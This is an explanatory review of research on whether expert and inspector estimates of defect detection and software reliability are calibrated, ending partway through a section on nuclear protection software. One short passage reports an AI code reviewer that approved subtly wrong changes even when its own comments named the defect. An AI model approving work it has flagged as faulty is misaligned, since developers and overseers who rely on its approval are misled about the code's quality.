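# Are expert estimates of reliability gains from assurance techniques calibrated?

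## What it means for a claimed reliability gain to be calibrated

Reactor shutdown systems, flight controls and railway signals can cause deaths when they fail, so their makers and regulators try beforehand to find faults and gain confidence that few remain. They use assurance techniques such as reviewing designs, running tests, proving properties of the code mathematically and bringing in outside assessors. The reduction in faults or failures that people credit to one of these techniques is its reliability gain. People often express the gain as a number, such as "this review finds 90% of defects" or "we are 95% sure the system fails less than once in a thousand uses". If the number comes from asking an experienced person rather than from counting outcomes, it is an elicited percentage.

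Researchers have long questioned how far to believe such percentages. Strigini and Fenton (1996) wrote in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* that most of the software industry relied on informal "engineering judgement" when it needed a failure probability, and that psychological experiments show people trust this judgement much more than they should. Littlewood (2000) wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the service records of recent civil aircraft had confirmed what engineers claimed for them in advance, but that engineers who were just as competent had produced the Ariane 5 rocket disaster.

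### Four quantities that sound alike

For example, the shutdown software in a chemical plant monitors the pressure and must close a valve when the pressure gets too high. Each time it has to act is called a demand. Someone might ask an expert for any of four numbers about this software.

| Quantity | A claim of this kind | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection effectiveness (the share of the defects present that a technique finds) | "The review found 90% of the defects" | A count of all the defects, including those the review missed |
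| Number remaining | "About five defects are left" | The defects that turn up later, for as long as anyone keeps looking |
| Probability of failure on demand | "It fails on one demand in 1,000" | Failures and demands, counted in use |
| Confidence in a bound | "I am 95% sure it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000" | Many such claims, each set against a failure probability that somebody has managed to measure |

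Converting the number of defects found into the number remaining is harder than people often assume, because an error in the share caught that seems tolerable can produce a much larger error in the number remaining. Suppose a review finds 45 defects. If it catches 90% of the defects present, the program had 50 and five remain. But *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median around 60%. At 60%, 30 defects remain, six times as many, and at 31% about 100 remain, twenty times as many.

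Fault counts are less definite than they look. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) point out in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that programmers identify a fault by the change that fixes it, and that many different changes would fix the same failure. Two teams debugging the same program could therefore list different faults.

Estimating failures from defects is harder still, because defects differ enormously in how often real use triggers them. Suppose a program has ten defects. One makes it fail on one demand in 100, and each of the other nine makes it fail on one demand in 100,000. If no two defects act on the same demand, the program fails on 1,009 demands in every 100,000. A review that finds only the nine rare defects has found 90% of the defects, but fixing them still leaves 1,000 failures per 100,000 demands, a reduction of less than 1%. Fixing the common defect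 alone would cut failures by 99%, even though a review that found only that defect would have a detection rate of 10%.

Real software can be nearly this lopsided. Littlewood reprints figures that E. N. Adams published in 1984 from problem reports on large IBM systems, with the faults sorted by how long each would take to cause a failure. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. For the first product in the table, multiplying each class's share of the faults by its failure rate shows that the 91% of faults that cause failures least often account for only about 12% of the expected failures, while the 0.7% that cause them most often account for over 40%. This roughly matches Boehm and Basili's rule of thumb that about 90% of downtime comes from at most 10% of the defects.

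The reliability gained from a technique therefore depends heavily on which defects it finds. Frankl and colleagues used probabilistic analysis to compare testing designed to find bugs with testing that simulates ordinary use. They constructed cases in which the method better at provoking failures produces the less reliable program, because it concentrates on faults that would rarely have affected users.

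Confidence in a bound is another kind of quantity, which describes how sure somebody is about a failure probability. Strigini and Fenton illustrate this with made-up but plausible figures. A program's expected failure rate is 9 in 100,000, just inside a requirement of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 21% chance that the program breaks the requirement. An expert could truthfully report either number, but a listener who heard only the expected rate would be much too confident that the program meets the requirement.

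### Calibration, accuracy and informativeness

An expert is calibrated if, over a long run of claims, those the expert puts at 90% come true about 90% of the time, those at 60% about 60% of the time, and so on. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the psychological research by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, uses this definition. Because calibration is a property of a set of claims, nobody can tell from a single 90% claim that turned out false whether the expert was overconfident or unlucky.

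Suppose an assessor claims that each of ten shutdown systems fails on fewer than one demand in 100, with 90% confidence in each claim. Years of use then show that six of the claims were true and four were false. At 90% confidence, about nine should have been true, so the assessor was overconfident. Overconfidence means stating probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or ranges too narrow, for how often one turns out to be right.

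If an assessor makes ten claims at 90% confidence and gets only six right, the result is probably not bad luck. A calibrated assessor would get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time if the claims were independent. Eight or fewer right would happen about 26% of the time and would show very little. But if all ten claims rest on one belief about one development method, they will be right or wrong together, and ten results provide little more evidence than one.

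Calibrated estimates can still be uninformative. If six of ten systems are good, an assessor who puts 60% on all ten claims is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which systems to install. An assessor who puts 95% on the six good systems and 5% on the four bad ones is slightly underconfident but far more useful, because those estimates are more informative, meaning they narrow things down more. Accuracy is how close the estimates are to what turned out to be true. A common measure of it for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. The assessor who puts 60% on every claim scores 0.24, and the one who distinguishes good systems from bad scores 0.0025. The overconfident expert who put 90% on every claim scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from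 answering 50% every time.

When experts give ranges instead of single probabilities, biased estimates and overly narrow ranges can produce the same poor hit rate. Suppose ten programs each contain between 25 and 35 defects, and an assessor gives "10 to 20" as a 90% range for every one. The estimates are biased low, and doubling every figure would correct them. Now suppose ten programs contain anywhere from 15 to 45 defects, 30 on average, and an assessor gives "28 to 32" as a 90% range each time. The average is right, but the ranges are too narrow, and only widening them would help. A manager could still safely use those ranges to budget for repairs across all ten programs, but a regulator could not safely use them to decide about one program.

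*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes these faults as overestimation and excessive precision. In its experiments, people overrated their own performance on difficult tasks and underrated it on easy ones. Excessive precision seems more persistent. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, notes that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. These findings concern human judgement in general, and specialists judging their own kind of system might do better or worse. Safety engineers also deliberately make their figures pessimistic. An assessor whose 90% claims always come true is miscalibrated too, though this error wastes money rather than endangering the public.

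### How much failure-free running supports a claim

To score the ten claims above, somebody had to discover which systems really did fail on fewer than one demand in 100. At the reliabilities that safety work calls for, hardly anyone can. A shutdown system may meet only ten real demands in its life. Suppose its assessor claimed one failure in 1,000 demands and the truth is one in 100, ten times worse. The system will still get through all ten demands without failing with probability 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. The clean record that follows is just what the assessor predicted, and it could hardly have come out otherwise. (Researchers sometimes score experts on questions with known answers instead, which helps only if skill at those questions carries over.)

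How long a clean record would be enough? If the true probability of failure on demand is p, one demand passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the true figure is below p, this run of luck should have a chance of at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a failure probability of one in a thousand per demand, it requires about 3,000 demands without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the same rule for demands and for hours of continuous running, along with the stricter version for 99% confidence, 4.6/p. If the program fails during testing and programmers repair the fault, Littlewood argues that the cautious course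 is to treat the result as a new program and restart the count from zero, since the repair may have introduced a worse fault.

For a failure probability of one in a thousand, this testing is expensive but possible. For catastrophic failures in civil airliners, the usual requirement is a rate below one in a billion per hour, which makes 3/p three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Those odds imply about 100 million flying hours, so confirming the rate at 95% confidence would take the whole working lives of about thirty such fleets without a failure.

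Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit using Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer who begins with no opinion and then watches a system run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of lasting a further t hours. When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify a 50% chance of lasting another thousand, and justifying the same chance for a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free observation.

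Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and calculated how long testers would wait on average to see a single failure. The expected wait is about 1.1 million years with one system on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. It drops to 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives only one input a day in real use. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so this reduction doesn't apply to them. A shutdown system that acts rarely is a better candidate if its tests run that quickly, but Butler and Finelli doubt that slow systems usually allow such fast tests.

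When somebody claims very high reliability before a system enters service, most of the confidence has to come from something other than the test results. In Strigini and Fenton's illustration, passing 10,000 tests lowers the chance of a bad product from 21% to 5%. A second program, from a development process with a better record, starts at 5% before testing and ends at 1%. The better record therefore lowers the initial chance by as much as the 10,000 tests did for the first program. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence such a record can justify. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and one had no prior view of it, the chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, well short of near-certainty, and few development methods have even ten documented successes at this level.

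All of this arithmetic assumes that test conditions match the conditions of use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the software stops doing its safety job. That combination never appears in the old operating logs, but a new plant occasionally sends it and the software fails, even though the plant's inputs differ from the old ones in only that respect. The rule also requires that somebody noticed every failure during the recorded operation. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made long simulated test runs more practical. With such runs, it is still uncertain whether the test equipment is reliable and whether each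 output is judged correctly.

### The safety case

Engineers set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim is the one the makers want a regulator to accept, and in some industries it names a safety integrity level, one of four standard bands of failure probability. Narrower claims support it, down to leaf claims, which rest directly on evidence. For the shutdown system, the top claim might be that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One leaf claim would be that it passed 3,000 simulated demands without failing. Others would be that the simulated demands matched those of the plant, and that the test rig would have caught any failure. The 3/p rule connects the test run to the top claim only if the other leaf claims hold, and for those engineers often have no count, only an expert's percentage.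 Two independent leaf claims at 90% each are both true with probability 81%. If the 90% comes from the assessor whose claims came true six times in ten, that probability is nearer 36%.

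## Inspectors and testers estimating how many defects they found

Researchers can check a claim about a code review the same day, whereas an assessor's claim about a shutdown system may never be possible to check. They plant known defects in a program, have somebody look for them, ask that person what share they think they found, and compare the answer with the actual share.

### Thirty engineers at Bosch Telecom

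*The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) describes a test of this kind with 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany, split evenly across three training sessions. Each developer worked alone, reading one module of C code from a system already in service with a checklist of 27 questions, such as whether each loop terminates correctly. Beforehand, the module's author or another very experienced developer had planted defects in it, reusing ones that had turned up earlier instead of inventing new ones. The three modules ran from 375 to 666 lines and contained 8, 10 and 11 known defects. After reading, each developer estimated what percentage of the defects they had found.

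El Emam and colleagues scored each answer by converting it into an implied total number of defects. For example, a developer who finds 15 defects and claims to have found 75% of them implies that the module contained 20. The relative error is the implied total minus the true total, divided by the true total, so it is negative when the developer underestimates the number of defects.

The median relative error in the implied totals was zero. A quarter of the developers implied totals at least 25% too low, and another quarter implied totals at least 21% too high. An implied total is 25% too low when a developer overstates the share of defects found by a third, for example by claiming 75% when the truth is 56%. One developer, far outside this range, found a good share of the defects but claimed to have found very few. This developer normally wrote software for a different platform, and El Emam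 and colleagues attribute the low claim to caution on an unfamiliar platform.

These developers had never done formal inspections or estimated defect numbers before, so an absence of bias is impressive. Experience didn't seem to help, as neither their self-rated experience with C nor that with the type of product had a statistically significant relationship with the size or direction of the error. This is weak evidence, because with 30 people a correlation below about 0.3 would not have been statistically significant in the test that El Emam and colleagues used, and most of the group rated themselves as fairly experienced.

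Selby's 1985 doctoral thesis, which El Emam and colleagues quote, supports the same conclusion. It compared code reading with two kinds of testing and asked people afterwards what share of the faults they had found. Their estimates correlated with the true shares at 0.57 overall and 0.79 for the code readers, which means they accounted for about a third of the variation in the true shares overall and a little over 60% for the readers. But a correlation only tests whether people who found more also claimed more. If three readers found 30%, 40% and 50% of the faults and claimed 60%, 80% and 100%, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though every claim was double the truth. Selby's thesis is better evidence than the Bosch study that people who find more faults claim more, but weaker evidence on whether their claims are too high or too low.

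### From the share found to the defects left

A median error of zero is little help to someone who has only one estimate for one module and wants to know how many defects remain in it.

The developer who found 15 defects and implied a total of 20 would have 5 left to find. If that total is 25% too low, the true total is 20/0.75, or about 27, and about 12 defects remain. If it is 21% too high, the true total is 20/1.21, or about 16.5, and only one or two remain. Half of the Bosch estimates had errors between these two, so the actual number remaining would be somewhere from one or two to about 12 only about half the time.

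Rearranging formulas in El Emam and colleagues' appendix shows how much the relative error grows between the total and the number remaining:

error in the number remaining = error in the total / (1 − share found)

A literature review they cite reports that inspections find 57% of defects on average, close to Boehm and Basili's median. At that share, a percentage error in the estimated total becomes 1/0.43, or about 2.3, times as large for the defects that remain. At 90%, it becomes ten times as large. For example, an inspector who has found 90% of the defects and believes there are no more underestimates the total by 10% and the number remaining by 100%.

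El Emam and colleagues judged the estimates mainly by whether they would lead to better decisions about reinspecting a module. They tried a rule of reinspecting if the estimate implied that too many defects per line remained or that too small a share had been found. They compared this rule with never reinspecting, because Bosch Telecom rarely reinspected anything. The rule was almost never worse, and it was far better under strict quality limits. However, never reinspecting is a weak baseline under strict limits, because nearly every module then needs reinspection. Always reinspecting would also beat that baseline, without any estimates, and the study doesn't compare the rule with always reinspecting.

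### Students choosing their best technique

In *On (Mis)Perceptions of Testing Effectiveness*, Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2024) asked final-year computing students in Madrid which of three techniques worked best for them. Each student used the techniques on three different C programs of a little over 200 lines each. In code reading, they worked out what each piece of the code did and compared the whole with its specification. In branch testing, they wrote tests to make every decision in the code go both ways. In equivalence partitioning, they divided the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and tested each group. Different students used the techniques on different programs and in different orders, so an easy program could not make one technique look better than it was.

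Each program contained seven planted faults (one version had six, by mistake), and every technique could in principle detect every fault. Afterwards the students answered a single question about which technique had helped them detect the most defects. The researchers compared the answers with the share of faults that each student had correctly reported when reading the program, or that the student's tests would have triggered. A year later they repeated the study with new students and six faults per program, including some that branch testing could not detect and others that equivalence partitioning could not detect.

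| | First study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Students whose answers counted | 23 | 37 |
| Students wrong about their best technique | 11 | 19 |
| Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | 0.245 | 0.193 |
| Mean cost of a wrong choice, in percentage points of faults found | 31 | 25 |
| Median cost of a wrong choice | 26 | 17 |
| Mean share found by code reading | 53% | 53% |
| Mean share found by branch testing | 66% | 46% |
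| Mean share found by equivalence partitioning | 82% | 47% |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what luck would produce, with 0 for luck alone and 1 for perfect agreement. Across both studies, 30 of 60 students (50%) were right, and about 34% would have been right by guessing. The students therefore beat guessing by 16 percentage points out of a possible 66, which gives the combined kappa of 0.24. The 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.44, so the students probably did better than guessing, but not by much.

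Vegas and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on such perceptions. The losses in the table make this advice look more urgent than it is for many of the students. In the repeat, 13 of the 19 students who chose wrongly picked a technique that found only one fault fewer than their best, which is a loss of 17 percentage points because there were six faults. Some mistakes in the first study were much worse, and one student chose a technique that was 86 points less effective than the best. Averaged over all students, including those who chose correctly, relying on their own choice would have lost about 13 points of effectiveness.

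The students in the first study also had little means of knowing the answer. For the two testing techniques, they designed their own tests but then ran a set that the researchers had prepared, so they never saw what their own tests would have revealed. In the repeat they ran their own tests, and agreement was no better. Kappa was only 0.29 between the technique they named and the one with which they had reported the most defects, but 0.56 between the technique they named and the one they thought they had applied best. Perhaps they were judging the technique by how well the work had seemed to go.

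Students judged code reading more accurately (combined kappa 0.42) than branch testing (0.12) or equivalence partitioning (0.17). Selby's code readers also made the best estimates. A plausible reason is that code readers see the fault itself, whereas testers see wrong outputs and may not know whether two of them have the same cause, though neither study tested this.

The bottom rows of the table show how much a detection rate can vary, which matters to anyone who wants to quote one. When the same researchers taught the same course a year later, the average share of faults found by equivalence partitioning dropped from 82% to 47%. They suspect the drop occurred because the faults were different, although the students and the way the tests were run had also changed. Results also varied widely between individuals. In the first study, three students' branch tests would have triggered none of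 the faults, while the average was 66%.

A detection rate therefore depends on the technique, the people using it and the faults present. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) draws on 68 papers. Wagner prefers to give each fault its own probability of escaping each technique, depending on how much effort people spend. Few companies could measure all those probabilities, so Wagner uses average effectiveness instead and calls it a coarse approximation. The same caution applies to the industry averages for defect removal that some models of nuclear software use.

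### Estimating the total from the overlap between inspectors

A manager can estimate what share of the defects inspectors found by comparing their lists instead of asking them. Biologists estimate the number of animals in a forest by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In software inspection, the second inspector's defects are the second catch, and those that the first inspector also found count as marked.

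Suppose the first inspector finds n₁ defects, the second finds n₂, and m defects are on both lists. If the second inspector is as likely to find a defect that the first one found as any other, then the share of the second list that is also on the first, m/n₂, should roughly equal the share of all N defects that the first inspector found, n₁/N. Solving for N gives

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one inspector finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain.

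The formula's weak point is its assumption that all defects are equally easy to find. Suppose a document contains ten obvious defects and ten subtle ones. Both inspectors find all the obvious ones, and each finds two subtle ones, but not the same two. Each list has 12 entries and 10 are shared, so the formula gives an estimate of 14.4 defects. The inspectors have found 14, so almost none seem to remain, but there are six more subtle defects. Inspectors who talk to each other while reading also cause an underestimate, because their lists become more alike. Inspectors who specialise in different kinds of defect cause an overestimate.

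*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested six versions of the method, some of which allow for differences in inspectors' ability or in how hard defects are to find. The data came from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had each read requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. The study combined the defect lists of people who had read the same document to form every possible team of two to six inspectors, then estimated the total number of defects from the overlap between each team's lists.

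The methods generally underestimated the total number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, none met the researchers' standard of a median error within 20% and no extreme outliers. With three inspectors, the median estimate from the version that did best overall was still 27% too low, and another version once gave a total fifteen times the true one. Results improved with four or more inspectors, and the researchers recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

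The Bosch developers, each working alone, had a median error of zero. This doesn't show that one engineer's opinion is more accurate than a statistical method that needs four engineers. The Bosch developers were reading code and the NASA staff were reading requirements, and El Emam and colleagues say they did not compare the two approaches. A median also doesn't measure how widely the estimates scatter. The comparison does show that replacing opinion with a formula doesn't automatically remove optimism. El Emam and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an inspector's estimate as the prior belief and the overlap as the new evidence.

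A less useful way to combine the two methods is to ask inspectors whether the estimate from overlap seems plausible. Briand and colleagues recount that researchers at Bell Labs, who had no documents with a known number of defects, did this, and the inspectors found the estimates plausible. But subtle defects that nobody finds are missing from both the lists and the inspectors' impressions, so both estimates could be too low.

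### What planted defects can hide

In 1972 Mills proposed planting defects in a program to estimate how many real ones it contained, using the same formula. The estimate is too low if planted defects are easier to find than real ones. Suppose testers find 8 of 10 planted defects and 12 real ones. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the 12 are 80% of the total, so there are 15 real defects and 3 remain. If testers find only 40% of real defects, there are 30 and 18 remain. Briand and colleagues cite 1984 work by Musa and colleagues, who argued that planted defects are much easier to find.

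The same bias would make an inspector's estimates look more accurate than they are. An inspector who finds 70% of the planted defects and estimates 70% would get a perfect score, but would be badly overconfident in giving that estimate for ordinary code if the true rate there is 50%. El Emam and colleagues reduced this risk by reusing real defects, but they could not remove it, because somebody had already found those defects and so they were all ones that people can find.

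The Bosch list of known defects may also have been incomplete. The modules came from real systems, and when a developer reported a genuine defect that nobody had planted, the researchers added it to the list. But a natural defect that all ten readers of a module missed would not be on it. If a module with 10 known defects really had 12, a developer who implied a total of 10 would score an error of zero when the true error was −17%. Correcting for any missing defects would shift the results toward overconfidence.

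The thirty estimates are also weaker evidence than thirty independent ones would be, because they concern only three modules. If a module's style of code makes people think they have found more defects than they have, ten readers of that module will share the error. The median estimate was somewhat too high for one module and too low for another, though the difference was not statistically significant. In a recent example of the same problem, *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result in AI Code Review* (2026) reports, as its title says, a finding that disappeared once the analysis allowed for clustering among related results.

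Vegas and colleagues limit their conclusions from the Madrid students to junior programmers with little testing experience. The Bosch developers estimated what share of the defects they had found, while the students ranked three techniques that often performed almost equally. Nobody did both tasks, so the two studies don't show that professionals judge themselves well and students badly. Someone whose estimates were each off by 10 percentage points would look decent on the first task and could easily fail the second.

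None of these people said how sure they were, so the Bosch results concern bias and accuracy, not calibration. El Emam and colleagues suggest that future studies ask inspectors for a distribution instead of a single figure, which would allow ranges such as "I am 90% sure I found between 50% and 80%". Judging by their data, when a developer's estimate implies 20 defects, the true number would fall between 17 and 27 only about half the time, so a 90% range would have to be wider.

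The Bosch engineers also had no reason to distort their estimates, since they made them in a training exercise and nothing depended on the numbers. El Emam and colleagues point out that a team behind schedule might exaggerate what it found so that its code could pass, and they recommend holding estimators accountable for the quality of the result.

### Estimates from real projects

Outside such exercises, the true answer is usually unknown. In *Determining Inspection Cost-Effectiveness by Combining Project Data and Expert Opinion*, Freimut, Briand and Vollei estimated how much repair work inspections had saved a Siemens division that made software for mobile networks. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on what would have happened to the defects without the inspections. They split the question into smaller ones that 23 experienced staff could answer, such as how long it takes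 to fix a design defect found in testing, and combined the answers with project records in a simulation. In the simulation, inspections of early analysis documents saved on average 67% of the repair work that would otherwise have been needed in later stages, design inspections 47%, and code inspections 12%.

Project records could be used to check some of the experts' smaller answers, all about unit testing, the stage at which developers test individual pieces of code. The experts were almost exactly right about coding defects, estimating 3.19 hours for an average repair against 3.2 in the records. They estimated 5.46 hours for design defects against 3.9 in the records (40% too high), and 9.97 hours for analysis defects against 6 (66% too high). They also estimated that 24.5% of the defects found in unit testing came from design, but the true figure was 17.0%, so their estimate was 44% too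 high. (The paper gives this overestimate as 25%, which does not follow from its own figures.) Freimut and colleagues suggest that developers estimate coding repairs best because they do them most often. If so, experts are least reliable about rare events, which also have the fewest records to check against.

When the researchers replaced these estimates with the recorded values, the simulated savings barely changed. They take this as support for the method, but it only means that these answers had little influence on the result. The estimate of how many code defects one missed design defect would cause had much more influence, and the project had no records of that number. An older model assumed that each missed defect causes exactly one defect at the next stage. With that assumption, inspections of analysis documents came out as the least worthwhile of the three kinds instead of the most.

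Freimut and colleagues chose between the two models by appealing to earlier research and the intuition of the company's quality team, both of which favoured early inspections. They may well be right, but the evidence for the size of the saving is expert opinion supported by more expert opinion, and the accurate estimate of coding repairs isn't enough to establish that size.

Developers' general beliefs about where defects occur are easier to compare with records. *Assessing Developer Beliefs* (Shrikanth and Menzies, 2019) checked eight such beliefs from a survey of 395 practitioners against the histories of 46 software projects. The most popular belief, that files changed by more developers have more bugs, was well supported. Just over half of the practitioners also agreed that recently created files tend to be buggy, but the correlation was often near zero. Only 46% agreed with the belief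 that the data supported most strongly, that files with more changes have more bugs.

That last result follows partly from how Shrikanth and Menzies measured bugginess. They counted the changes to a file that fixed something, and a file with more changes of every kind will usually have more fixes among them. They also counted a correlation as strong only above 0.7, a threshold they describe as debatable, so a belief can fail their test and still contain some truth. Even so, a belief's popularity among developers was a poor guide to how well it fitted the data. Inspectors who use such beliefs to decide where to look, and then estimate the remaining defects from what they find there, may carry the error into their estimates.

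### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

The Bosch developers reviewed colleagues' code, but reviewers now also read large amounts of code from AI agents, where some of their usual clues may no longer work. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes reviewers who go back to reading every line because the agent gives no sign of which parts it was less sure about. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects practitioners' complaints that polished AI code is harder to review and that reading a lot of it is exhausting. If reviewers judge code partly by how careful it looks, they could overestimate what share of the defects they have caught in code that always looks careful. However, this evidence from the two papers is opinion about reviewing and does not measure how many defects reviewers missed.

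*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that little earlier research had examined how reviewers decide that an AI-written change is trustworthy enough to approve. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) recommends controlled studies of how such changes affect reviewers' calibration, among other questions. The Bosch experiment would be easy to repeat with AI-written code, though it would be better to ask participants for ranges this time.

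Researchers do have counts for AI reviewers. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked right but were wrong. At its high-effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 of the wrong changes, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. It may have judged that the task did not require the behaviour in question. Anyone calculating this reviewer's detection effectiveness has to decide whether those 16 defects count as found, which depends on whether somebody reads the comments before the change goes in or the approval alone is enough to release it.

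## Nuclear protection software: expert figures for verification against the operating record

A nuclear reactor's protection system must shut the reactor down when a measurement such as temperature or pressure crosses a set limit. Software increasingly does this job as plants replace their analogue electronics, and regulators would like to know the software's probability of failure on demand so they can include it in a plant's overall risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published one attempt to calculate that probability, *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model for Quantifying the Probability of Software*, by Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2018).

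The researchers asked nuclear software specialists how likely good, medium and poor verification and validation (V&V) are to catch a defect. V&V means checking that a product meets its specification and that the specification meets the need. The specialists judged other people's V&V for nuclear safety software in general, whereas the Bosch developers had judged their own reading of one module just after finishing it.

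### From quality of work to failure probability

The method is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the quantities that feed into it. When someone enters evidence about one quantity, the probabilities of the others are updated using Bayes' theorem. The NRC network covers five phases of a program (requirements, design, implementation, testing and installation), and the first four steps below are repeated in each phase.

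1. An assessor scores the phase's activities, such as hazard analysis or writing test plans, as good, medium or poor. Medium means that the team did everything required satisfactorily. From these scores the network infers the overall quality of the development work and, separately, of the V&V.
2. The quality of the development work determines how many defects people introduce per function point, a unit of software size that depends on what a program does, not on how long it is. Multiplying by the number of function points gives the number of new defects.
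3. The quality of the V&V determines the chance of catching each new defect. It also determines a separate chance of catching each defect left over from earlier phases.
4. Defects that the V&V misses pass into the next phase.
5. After installation, the number of remaining defects times the average probability that one defect causes a failure on a demand gives the software's probability of failure on demand.

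The researchers' base case is a protection program of 50 function points with medium quality throughout. On average, it goes like this:

| Phase | New defects | Chance of catching a new defect | Chance of catching an older defect | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 19.7 | 79% | – | 4.1 |
| Design | 42.6 | 79% | 46% | 11.0 |
| Implementation | 49.5 | 84% | 48% | 13.7 |
| Testing | 19.9 | 73% | 70% | 9.5 |
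| Installation | 12.6 | 80% | 70% | 5.3 |

In the design phase, for example, V&V catches 33.8 of the 42.6 new defects and 1.9 of the 4.1 left over from the requirements, so 11.0 remain. Over all of development, people introduce about 144 defects and catch about 139 of them, or 96%.

Changing one quality at a time isolates the reliability gain from better V&V. Raising the installation phase's V&V from medium to good cuts the remaining defects by 65%, from 5.3 to 1.9. The same improvement in testing cuts them by 28%. In the requirements phase it makes almost no difference, because V&V in later phases can still catch the defects it misses.

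Step 5 assumes that failures fall in proportion to defects, so these percentages also apply to the failure probability. This assumption can be badly wrong. In the IBM figures that Littlewood reprinted, a small share of defects caused most of the failures. One expert the NRC team consulted objected that the assumption treats every fault as equally likely to cause a failure, but the team kept it for simplicity.

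### Three rounds of questions

Chu and colleagues consulted experts in three rounds. In the first, 13 specialists in software development and V&V commented on the structure of the network, which was revised in response to some of their comments. For instance, they pointed out that each phase's checks are designed to find defects introduced in that phase and are less likely to find those from earlier phases, which is why the table above has a separate column for earlier defects.

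The numbers came from the second round, which used seven experts from different organisations, all with hands-on experience of nuclear plant systems. Their questionnaire asked for over 1,100 probabilities about the scored activities alone. The NRC team told them to skip questions they lacked the knowledge to answer, and only two completed the questionnaire. Some gave single numbers where it asked for ranges, or answered only for medium quality. Two believed that the installation phase neither adds nor removes defects, although in the finished network better V&V helps most in that phase.

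On the form, experts were asked for a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the detection probabilities. An expert who answers 47%, 68% and 89% thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below 68%, with a 5% chance that it is below 47% and a 5% chance that it is above 89%. The outer two figures therefore form a 90% range, which experts in the Bosch study were never asked for. Such ranges could in principle be scored for calibration.

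Scoring them would require knowing what the ranges describe, though. A range may reflect an expert's uncertainty about the average detection rate, or the expert's belief that the rate varies from one program to another. The second kind of range can be wide even if the expert knows the average exactly. The NRC team used the answers to represent both uncertainty about the average and variation between programs.

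To combine the answers, the team fitted a bell curve to each expert's three figures, drew random samples from all the curves, and fitted a single distribution to the pooled samples. The team weighted everyone who answered a question equally and did not use performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

In the third round, one person scored the activities for each of two real systems. One was the loop operating control system (LOCS) of a test reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, and its scorer was a laboratory staff member who used it. The other was IDiPS-RPS, a prototype Korean reactor protection system, and its scorer had helped develop it and taken part in the first two rounds.

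The network turns mixed scores into near-certain results. The LOCS scorer rated nine of the V&V activities in the implementation phase as medium and nine as poor, and the network gave a 97% probability that the phase's V&V was poor. For the requirements phase, ten medium scores and five poor ones produced a 99% probability that the V&V was medium. A poor score is slightly stronger evidence of poor V&V than a medium score is of medium V&V, and the network compounds this small difference over nine pairs of scores because it treats the scores as independent. But all the scores came from one person, and a harsh or lenient scorer would shift them together. The NRC team acknowledged that the activities might depend on one another but ignored this to keep the network simple.

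### How far apart the experts were

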